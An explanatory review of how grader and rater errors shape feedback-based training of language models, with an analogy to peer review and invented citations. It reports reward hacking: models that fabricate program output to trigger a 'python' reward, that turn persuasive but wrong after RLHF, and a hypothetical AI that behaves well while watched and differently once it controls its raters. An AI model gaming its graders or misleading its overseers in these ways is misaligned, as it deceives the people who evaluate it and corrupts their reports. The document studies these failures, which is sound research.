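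Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's claim concerns an AI that optimizes hard for human ratings, and doesn't establish that training on ratings produces such an AI. He believes it would, because whenever high ratings and good results conflict during training, the AI is rewarded for high ratings. Tyre replies that raters would severely punish any attempt to seize control of them, so a model might learn a simple aversion to harming people before it understood how the ratings worked. Wentworth answers that an AI that understood its training well would behave well in tests because it expected people to rate them, and could act differently once it controlled the raters. By the end, Tyre finds this a reasonable guess but remains wary of confident predictions about such systems.

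The formula for β helps show how much optimization Yudkowsky's scenario needs. Suppose one output in a billion manipulates the rater and scores 1, while ordinary outputs score 0.9. At β = 0.1, training makes the manipulative output only 2.7 times as likely, so it remains extremely rare. It would become the most common output only if β fell below about 0.005, or if training at β = 0.1 were repeated for about 21 rounds, with the distance measured from the latest model each time. Under moderate optimization, then, the main danger comes from flaws that are already common and that raters overlook.

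This is somewhat reassuring about present methods, but it assumes that training adjusts each output separately. Real training changes parameters that all outputs share, so rewarding a model for mild flattery could also make it more likely to deceive. And an AI that planned its actions to get high ratings would not have to wait for training to make manipulation more common. Yudkowsky is describing perfect maximization, where a penalty for moving away from the starting model no longer offers protection.

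### The reply from noisy labels

In Zack Davis's 2024 fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist believes that raters' mistakes will teach an AI to game its training. An optimist replies that neural networks can learn from very bad data. They can learn to recognize handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so the optimist asks why biased ratings should cause death and not just a small loss of performance.

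Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for each correct one. The networks still classified more than 90 percent of test images correctly. The random labels are spread over all ten digits, so of every 101 labels on images of a 7, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits. With enough examples, a network can learn from that small difference. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks need more data as the share of correct labels falls.

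Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data accumulates if every wrong label is equally likely and the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90 percent, just above the roughly 89 percent of labels that are wrong in the digit example. With two labels, "approve" and "reject", the limit is 50 percent. Likewise, a grader with equal false positive and false negative rates has a positive J exactly when that shared rate is below 50 percent.

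These results are good evidence that a low detection rate alone isn't enough to ruin training, but they don't help a model trained on B's verdicts. According to Davis's optimist, learning works if the correct label keeps at least a small lead over every wrong one. When a flaw is hidden from B, the label is always "approve", so a network that learned perfectly from a billion such labels would learn to approve. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues) explains that claims of robustness typically assume that errors don't depend on an example's features once its true class is known. When errors depend on the features, it matters where they fall as well as how many there are.

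The reply works even if errors aren't perfectly random. Rolnick and colleagues' networks also tolerated wrong labels that were biased toward easily confused digits. If a confident tone misleads 40 percent of raters, the correct verdict is still the most common one. The reply runs into trouble with flaws that most raters miss, and the experiments on tone and on fact-checking suggest that such flaws exist.

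A policy produces the outputs that the rater judges, so a mistake that earns a reward becomes more common during training. A network that recognizes digits doesn't affect how people write them, so if it misreads an odd style of 7 found in 1 percent of images, it loses at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. Suppose instead that 1 percent of a model's outputs have a hidden flaw and earn a reward of 1, while all others are correct and earn 0.9. After training, the flawed share is 2.7 percent at β = 0.1, 6.9 percent at 0.05 and 60 percent at 0.02. Experiments in which a network learns from a fixed set of labels can't show this effect, however noisy the labels are.

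### Averaging over several raters

Rater A's errors did little harm in the example because A judged each output anew every time the model produced it. When developers reuse a reward model's scores instead, a single chance error can become permanent. Suppose a reward model memorizes the average verdict on each output, β is 0.1, and neither rater makes false rejections. The next table shows how many outputs are flawed after training if several raters like A, or several like B, judge each output.

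| Raters per output | Flawed, raters like A | Flawed, raters like B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 31.8% |

With one verdict per output, A is no better than B, because the memorized score for a flawed output that A missed by chance is the same as the score for a correct one. More verdicts per output expose the difference. Real reward models don't memorize, and they can combine information from similar outputs, much like asking more raters. But *Iterative Data Smoothing* finds that a reward model fitted in the standard way to limited data still leads to over-optimization. A large volume of ratings is therefore valuable when errors are random, but a thousand raters who share B's blind spots are no better than one.

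The detection rate also depends on how verdicts are combined. If each of three raters has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw, a majority notices it only 21.6 percent of the time. With nine raters, this falls to about 10 percent. Majority voting lowers the detection rate because each rater is more likely to miss the flaw than to notice it. Averaging the verdicts preserves the information that a few raters objected. Rejecting an output when any of the three raters objects would catch 65.7 percent of flaws, though it would also multiply false rejections.

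Majority votes work better when raters compare two answers. A rater who has a 30 percent chance of noticing the flaw in one answer, and otherwise guesses, prefers the correct answer 65 percent of the time. A majority of nine such raters chooses the correct answer about 83 percent of the time. If no rater can see the flaw, all nine are guessing. In that case, if the flawed answer also looks better, a larger panel is more likely to choose it.

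Using raters with different blind spots can prevent some of the damage that averaging alone can't. If a second rater always catches a different 30 percent of the flawed outputs from B, averaging the two raters' verdicts reduces the share of flawed outputs after training from 31.8 to 21.2 percent.

Developers can afford to use many AI judges, but the judges' mistakes overlap, as the AI reviewers' criticisms did. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. In the same study, smarter ways of combining the judges' votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Another study had more success with a method that accounts for the judges' shared biases. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to produce the flaws that all the judges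 miss.

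## Training experiments with graders whose errors are known

The example of raters A and B suggests that scattered misses only slow training, while misses concentrated on one kind of flaw can spoil the model. Researchers can test this on tasks with known answers. They take a program that grades correctly, make it err in a chosen way and train a model on its grades. They then use the original program to measure the model's true accuracy. This test is impossible on most tasks that need human raters, because nobody has a complete list of what the raters miss.

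### Random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on math problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem. An answer earned 1 if its final result was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For a random share of the problems, the researchers swapped the rewards, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0.

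With correct rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 5 percent to a peak of 75.85 percent. With the rewards swapped on 40 percent of problems, it still reached 72.02 percent. With half of them swapped, the model failed to learn.

When 40 percent of rewards are swapped, most rewards early in training can go to wrong answers. If 5 percent of the model's training answers were correct, then 3 percent of all its answers were correct and rewarded, while 38 percent were wrong and rewarded, so wrong answers received more than nine in ten rewards. But a correct answer still had a 60 percent chance of a reward, compared with 40 percent for a wrong one. That difference of 0.2 is J, and it was enough to push training toward correct answers. J is zero when half of the rewards are swapped.

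J did not predict how well each model would learn. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that a J of 0.2 should make training about five times slower, yet Qwen improved quickly. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, fell to zero accuracy when 30 percent of problems had swapped rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Lv and colleagues attributed this to weaker reasoning, since Llama did much worse than Qwen even with correct rewards.

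The harm from grading errors also depends on whether they affect one answer or every answer to a problem. Lv and colleagues swapped the verdicts for whole problems because they expected errors on single answers to do less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks that found the opposite. Flipping 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15 percent of groups left the best result within 2 points of the error-free run.

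This probably happens because training compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to an easy problem and the grader wrongly rejects one. That answer gets a value of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4, although all eight are equally good. If the grader rejects all eight, the model learns nothing from the problem, which is harmless. A rater's slip usually affects a single answer, so the programming study is the better guide to human carelessness.

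Random errors lower scores more when training is short or when developers keep the model close to where it started. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, which fixed the amount of training and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The direction of the errors also matters. In Rad and colleagues' own programming experiments, training with an error-free grader produced a score of 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the grader mostly rejected good programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted bad ones.

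Another reason to be careful with the 72 percent is that random rewards can greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math models, which are close relatives of the one Lv and colleagues used. *Spurious Rewards* found this effect in Qwen2.5-Math models but not in Llama or OLMo models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain on MATH-500 was 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones.

Researchers disagree about why. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits. One of these is writing solutions in the style of Python code, which helps these models with math. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the models had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.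 *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on how good the model already is at the task. In its experiments, Llama also improved with random rewards on some logic tasks it was already good at, which memorized math problems can't explain.

Lv and colleagues' model did not improve when its rewards carried no information, so their result isn't purely an artifact of this kind. But much of the improvement probably came from ability the model already had. They tested this by ignoring the answers and rewarding 40 phrases, such as "First, I need to", that often appear in careful reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined because the model went back over its work so many times that it ran out of space before answering.

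A very poor grader can therefore bring out a skill that a model already has, but these experiments are much weaker evidence that such a grader could teach the model a new one.

### Rewards for a single word

Egashira and colleagues trained two small open models using graders with systematic errors. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the models initially got about a fifth of the problems right. Each grader in the table departs from correct grading by one rule, and the percentages are the models' true accuracy after training.

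| The grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
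| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by between 1.5 and 13.5 points. Rejecting a common format had almost no effect on scores, because the models stopped using that format. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic, so false negatives of this kind delay a model until it finds a way around them.

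False positives did more damage, and the two words had very different effects. When "Certainly" earned a reward, the models learned to open with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem" and then did the sum as usual. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned 1, so training no longer favored the correct ones. Accuracy stayed at roughly the level it had reached by then.

When "python" earned a reward, the models wrote a short Python program instead of just adding the word to an ordinary answer. They couldn't run the program, so they made up its output. For the sum above, one answer gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637. A made-up result always earned 1, while careful arithmetic earned 1 only when it was right, so the models gave up careful arithmetic. Every answer then earned the same reward, so the training couldn't bring the old method back.

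Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with "conditional advantage". This is how much better or worse a perfect grader would rate outputs containing a trigger, such as a word, than other answers to the same questions. It is positive for "Certainly" and negative for "python". How often the model uses the trigger before training also matters. The researchers trained OLMo on 51 more graders, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these graders are shown below.

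| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases were about equally bad signs. With the more common one, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, while with the rarer one it learned arithmetic before the shortcut could spread. A model can't learn a shortcut that it never happens to use. Another version of Qwen, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

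A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how good the trained model will be. In one comparison, a grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, whether too high or too low. A second grader accepted them on only one side of the right answer, so it made fewer errors at first. The second grader produced worse models, particularly with OLMo, probably because it kept pushing the answers in one direction.

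Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" rule unreliable. When the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models didn't learn to include the word, and training went almost as well as with a correct grader.

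The average rewards may explain this. An answer with made-up output is nearly always wrong, so its average reward depends on how often the grader accepts it, and is about 1, 0.8 or 0.5. An ordinary answer earns only 0.2 on average at first, but it earns more as the model improves. At a 50 percent acceptance rate, ordinary arithmetic earns more than making up the result once the model gets over half of its sums right. At 80 percent, reaching that point takes much longer, and made-up output can become more common in the meantime. At 100 percent, arithmetic can never earn more than making up the result, just as correct outputs could never earn more than outputs with flaws hidden from rater B. If a rater catches each kind of flaw even half the time, correct outputs earn clearly more than flawed ones.

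### Tests that let bugs through

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring grader errors rather than planted ones, such as a reward for the word "python". MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, checks each program with about three tests. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem and rejects many programs that pass the original tests.

Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 of these problems in ten runs. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and five rewarded programs that passed the extended tests. The runs were otherwise the same. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, which rules out choosing a convenient measure after seeing the results.

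The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on problems the models had not trained on, and the statistical upper limit on the harm was 0.75 points. Some of the extra reward was deserved, because the extended tests wrongly rejected some good programs. But Zhang examined all 2,821 suspect programs and found that about half were wrong.

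The wrong programs didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. This matches the two-rater example when B makes no false rejections, because a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass the tests. The models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs before training.

The leaks also differed from problem to problem. "Python" worked on every sum, so a model that learned it once could keep using it, but a wrong program that passes one problem's three tests earns no reward on the next problem. Even on the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs that earned a reward were different from one another, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

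This experiment gave leaks little chance to do harm. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved their scores by at most about 3 points in either group, so bad rewards had little improvement to undo. On new problems whose original tests were also leaky, the models trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse. But five problems accounted for most of that gap, and it didn't reappear clearly in the two other model families Zhang tried. The result is good evidence that scattered leaks can be harmless over a short run, but weaker evidence about a larger model that trains for longer.

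### Graders that get worse as models improve

The grader followed a fixed rule in all of these experiments, but its error rate could change because the model changed. The false positive rate of the grader that accepted near misses rose to almost 1 by about step 50. AI judges can become less accurate in a similar way even when no one has planted an error.

Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones. The study involved no training. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably harder to see because it has stopped making the obvious ones. A grader's detection rate can therefore fall because the model has improved, even if the model has learned nothing about the grader.

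In another study they cite, an AI judge used rubrics to grade medical answers during training. As the model improved, the judge credited it with meeting more of the criteria. Early on, 39 percent of these new credits were mistakes, rising to 65 percent later. That share could rise even if the judge got no worse, because once the model meets the easy criteria, most further credit is undeserved. A stronger judge showed no such trend. But even when the stronger judge graded the training answers, AI judges that didn't use the rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, so the rubrics had left out something important.

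When researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, models learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never learned to exploit the other two. The models took longer to find the biases that had less to do with the task.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which AI judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Lv and colleagues' grader was right only 60 percent of the time and still brought Qwen close to its best score. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that accuracy isn't all that matters. The results would make sense if the judges' mistakes followed a pattern that the model could learn.

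Lv and colleagues also trained models with ordinary reward models, which had learned from human ratings of everyday requests and agreed with the human choice 85, 75 or 65 percent of the time. When GPT-4o compared the resulting answers, the model trained with the 85 percent reward model beat the one trained at 75 percent by only 4 percentage points, but beat the one trained at 65 percent by about 25. Human evaluators gave similar results. A reward model seems able to disagree with the raters a quarter of the time without much harm. However, these percentages measure agreement with the raters, including any blind spots they share.

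### Human judges before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback-based training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem.

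The rewards came from reward models and tests rather than from the people who judged the outputs. For the story task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another with one built from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they first watched people check programs and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated people fairly well, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's, compared with 0.63 between two people.

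The judges worked on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training. The 35 judges on the story task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten judges on the programming task were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. The researchers had dismissed applicants who agreed with everything, were careless or used ChatGPT.

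Judges earned more for correct verdicts. On story questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict earned $1.50, so a judge who used the full three minutes made between $30 and $60 an hour. On programs, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. The judges had more reason to be careful than most raters in the union's survey.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
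|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first two columns of percentages are false positive rates. To make the rates comparable, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Before training, the judges caught between 53 and 70 percent of wrong outputs, which is much better than the journal reviewers did with planted errors. Afterward they caught 35 and 30 percent in the two story settings and 52 percent in programming. In one setting, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

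The models had barely become more accurate, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used all of their time on the stories in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of judges, depending on the setting, so the change was not caused by a few gullible people.

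The judges' comments suggest how training changed the models' answers. The original story model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, or cited evidence that made no sense. The trained model defended one answer throughout and made up more convincing quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code without the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first. The judges couldn't follow the code, so they relied on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

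As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, not training in general, was the cause.

### What happened when the reward model could read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code. They found that the story task allowed the model only about 480 tokens, or word fragments, of text, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer from the shortened versions. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

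A model in this position can't learn to be correct and isn't rewarded for trying. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. It then had to defend that answer whether or not the story supported it.

They reran the setting that used general preferences, this time giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing.

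Restoring the full stories accounted for only part of the change. When the researchers shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or on how it answered. The researchers had too little computing power to separate these causes.

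Wen and colleagues said the missing information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check a long source either. This argument has some merit. At four minutes per thousand words, an average story would take about 15 minutes to read, and the judges had three. A reward model that can't see the story is a crude imitation of a rater who doesn't have time to read it. But the published study never mentioned this choice and presented the setup as standard practice. The judges' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

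As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained with perfect rewards, and they reported that correctness improved on both tasks. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something useful from them, perhaps from the wording of the answer choices. In that case, the reward model's lack of information would have done more of the damage than the trained model's.

People did approve more of the trained model's mistakes. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, and nothing they found suggests that the judges' verdicts were miscounted. Their critique changes the explanation for the higher approval. The original study is good evidence that a model becomes more misleading when neither it nor its grader can tell what is true, but poor evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward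 misleading people, and object only to using this study to measure how much it does.

Nobody knows whether people would have found the corrected model's mistakes more convincing. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers people approved, could have risen even as the model became more accurate, and people might still have accepted fewer wrong answers overall. If they approved 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training, they would have accepted a wrong answer on about 24 percent of all questions. If they approved 70.2 percent afterward, but only 28 percent of answers were wrong, they would have accepted a wrong answer on about 20 percent of all questions.

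The programming result is less affected because most of the problem descriptions were intact. The code cut off about 30 percent of them and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment without these limits. The rise from 29.6 to 47.9 percent is the study's best remaining evidence about people, though it rests on ten students and a reward based on only two easy tests.

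### From programs to people

A program that accepts "python" does so every time, but human raters differ in which flaws they notice. If half of a group of raters would notice a particular flaw, an output with that flaw earns about half the average reward of a sound one. The results with the unreliable "python" rule suggest that this may be enough to keep the flaw from becoming dominant. Disagreement among raters may therefore protect against the worst outcomes as long as some of them see the problem, even though it looks like a defect when researchers measure it.

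People can also notice when a model's answers become strange. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge approved answers that consisted only of an opening such as "Thought Process:", and 94 percent of the model's outputs ended up like this. In another, half of the runs on a math task collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A person would spot either problem within minutes, and the developers could then change the instructions or start again.

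Egashira and colleagues tried a version of this by using the correct grader at intervals. Using it on one training step in ten was enough to prevent a plateau, though progress was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept using the trigger words, but with correct arithmetic. Occasional checks by experts might help raters in the same way, if the experts can see what the raters miss.

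Some flaws escape nearly everyone. The workers who overlooked errors in authoritative answers and the crowd that agreed on false statements behaved more like the rule that always accepts "python" than the one that accepts it half the time. Such flaws don't look strange, so nobody has an obvious reason to call in an expert. The experiments with programs can't measure how many flaws are of this kind.

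These experiments also use small models and narrow tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, though Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of that size. Small models may make graders look safer than they are, because a model can't exploit an error that it isn't capable of triggering. A more capable model can write in more styles and construct better arguments, so it has more ways to find something that raters wrongly approve.

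In Wen and colleagues' study, the reward stayed fixed throughout training, and people saw the results only at the end. Developers who collect new ratings as the model changes, as OpenAI did when it trained CriticGPT, can correct a reward model that has begun to give bad outputs high scores, but only when raters can recognize the flaws. None of these experiments measured which flaws a group of raters tended to miss, trained a model on new judgments from the same people, and then tested those people again.

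## Observations of live publishing and deployed chatbots

Journal publishing, like AI training, changes work to suit its judges. After a rejection, a researcher can revise the paper, send it to another journal and remember what the reviewers disliked. The trials at medical journals left out this adaptation, because nobody had shaped the planted errors to get past a reviewer. Records of real papers and chatbots include its effects, but they don't come with a list of the errors.

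### How authors adapt to reviewers

Authors can study what gets accepted. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) analyzed records from OpenReview, a website where many AI conferences run their reviews, and found that factors other than scientific novelty significantly affect acceptance. It examined features such as a paper's structure, its share of figures and tables, and how authors answered reviewers, and it offers guidelines based on the results. Following such advice may make a paper clearer, or may only make it look more like accepted papers.

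Experience seems to help too. According to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), 80 percent of the papers accepted at ICLR 2022, a large AI conference, had an experienced author, compared with 60 percent of the rejected ones. The odds of acceptance were about 2.7 times as high for papers with an experienced author. Experienced researchers probably do better work, so knowing what reviewers like may explain only a small part of the difference.

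Acceptance also affects who stays in the field. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that hiring and tenure often depend on peer-reviewed publications and that success at NeurIPS can lead directly to job offers. If researchers with careless habits publish more and get more jobs, those habits will spread even if nobody tries to fool a reviewer. Feedback-based training can also reinforce careless habits in a model without any intention to deceive.

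Resubmission can get a flawed paper published even if its author learns nothing. Suppose reviewers accept 25 percent of flawed papers and 60 percent of sound ones, and authors try up to four journals. About 68 percent of the flawed papers and 97 percent of the sound ones will then be published. A sound paper is 2.4 times as likely as a flawed one to be accepted at any one journal, but only 1.4 times as likely to be published eventually. In this respect, random errors do more harm in publishing than in training, because one mistaken acceptance is enough to publish a paper, while training averages over many verdicts.

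*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models conference submission as a game. A conference announces the review score it requires, and authors choose between submitting there and settling for an outlet that is sure to accept the paper. Because rejected authors can resubmit, the conference usually has to set its threshold above the quality it wants. The gap must be larger when reviewers are less accurate or authors are more patient. Keeping track of a paper's past reviews can reduce the reviewing burden without lowering quality.

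Authors still get far fewer attempts than a model in training, although each attempt gets several human reviews. ICLR (2026) reports 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four per paper if withdrawn papers were also reviewed. A hypothetical training run with 100 steps, 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt would produce 102,400 attempts, all scored by a reward model. An author who submitted five papers a year for 30 years would receive 150 decisions, most of them after weeks or months of waiting. A written review contains much more information than a single score, but this can hardly make up for such a large difference in the number of attempts.

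A new submission also usually goes to new reviewers, so a trick that impressed one group may fail with the next, and only habits that please most reviewers keep working. A reward model, by contrast, often stays the same throughout a training run, which gives the policy time to learn its peculiarities.

Peer review may be moving toward a fixed judge, because some reviewers now let AI models write their reviews. ICLR's organizers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. If many reviewers rely on the same few models, authors can test drafts on those models before submitting, which would give them many more attempts and much faster feedback.

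NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, while staying silent or critical in the private discussion. Some authors may thus already be getting higher scores by persisting, without improving their papers. But area chairs could see the private discussion, and the conference rejected some papers with high scores after an area chair found a serious problem.

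Most authors also want their results to be true, or at least don't want colleagues to find out that they are false. These motives guard against flaws an author knows about, but do little about flaws the author never notices. The training algorithm optimizes only the reward, apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Invented citations in accepted papers

An AI model asked for references may invent papers. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, looked for such references in 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases, but gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzes the list and uses 53, about 1.1 percent of the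 papers checked. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

Ansari classified 66 of the citations as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Another four had a valid link or identifier that led to a different paper, which might have reassured a reviewer who clicked on it. Others should have been easy to catch, such as one that named its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and two that began with "Firstname Lastname".

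GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, and Goldman reports that ICLR has hired it to check future submissions. But other researchers have found the same problem. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted a reference only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 2.2 million citations from AI and computer security conferences, then checked the unmatched ones by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) did much the same for three conferences on language technology, focusing on citations to papers from those conferences or to preprints.

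| Audit | Papers from 2025 | What it counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 at NeurIPS | At least one confirmed invented citation | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | At least two likely invented citations | About 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 14,607 at eight conferences | At least one citation with an untraceable or wrong title | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 at three conferences | At least one citation that could not be matched to a real work | 2.6% |

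The higher NeurIPS figure is more than four times the lower one, even though it uses a stricter threshold of two citations per paper. GPTZero presents its list as a minimum, so it may have missed many cases. The higher figure could also include false alarms, since Russinovich and colleagues call their cases "likely".

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked his earlier claim that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. The first audit had extracted citations from PDFs, and none of the 939 it flagged turned out to be fabricated. A more careful search found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14 percent, all of which the first audit had missed. The audits by GPTZero, Xu and Sakai are less prone to false alarms because people checked the flagged citations, but they could still have missed fabrications that the software didn't flag.

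The upward trend is clearer than the exact rate. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that invented references at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Fabricated references show a similar rise in medicine, from a lower level. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found fabricated references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They remain a small share of all references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the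 total as 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000.

### Why several reviewers miss the same citation

If four reviewers each had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing an invented citation, all four would miss it 24 percent of the time. If none of them looks up references, all four will almost always miss it, and adding a fifth reviewer who doesn't look them up won't help. The miss is systematic because it depends on the kind of flaw. Reviewers who would probably notice a faulty experiment can all miss an invented citation because none of them looks up references.

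NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to a board statement quoted by Goldman. But flagging a citation that looks odd is much less work than looking up every reference. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection has 39 references. At a minute each, checking them would add 39 minutes to its review, most of it spent confirming that real papers exist.

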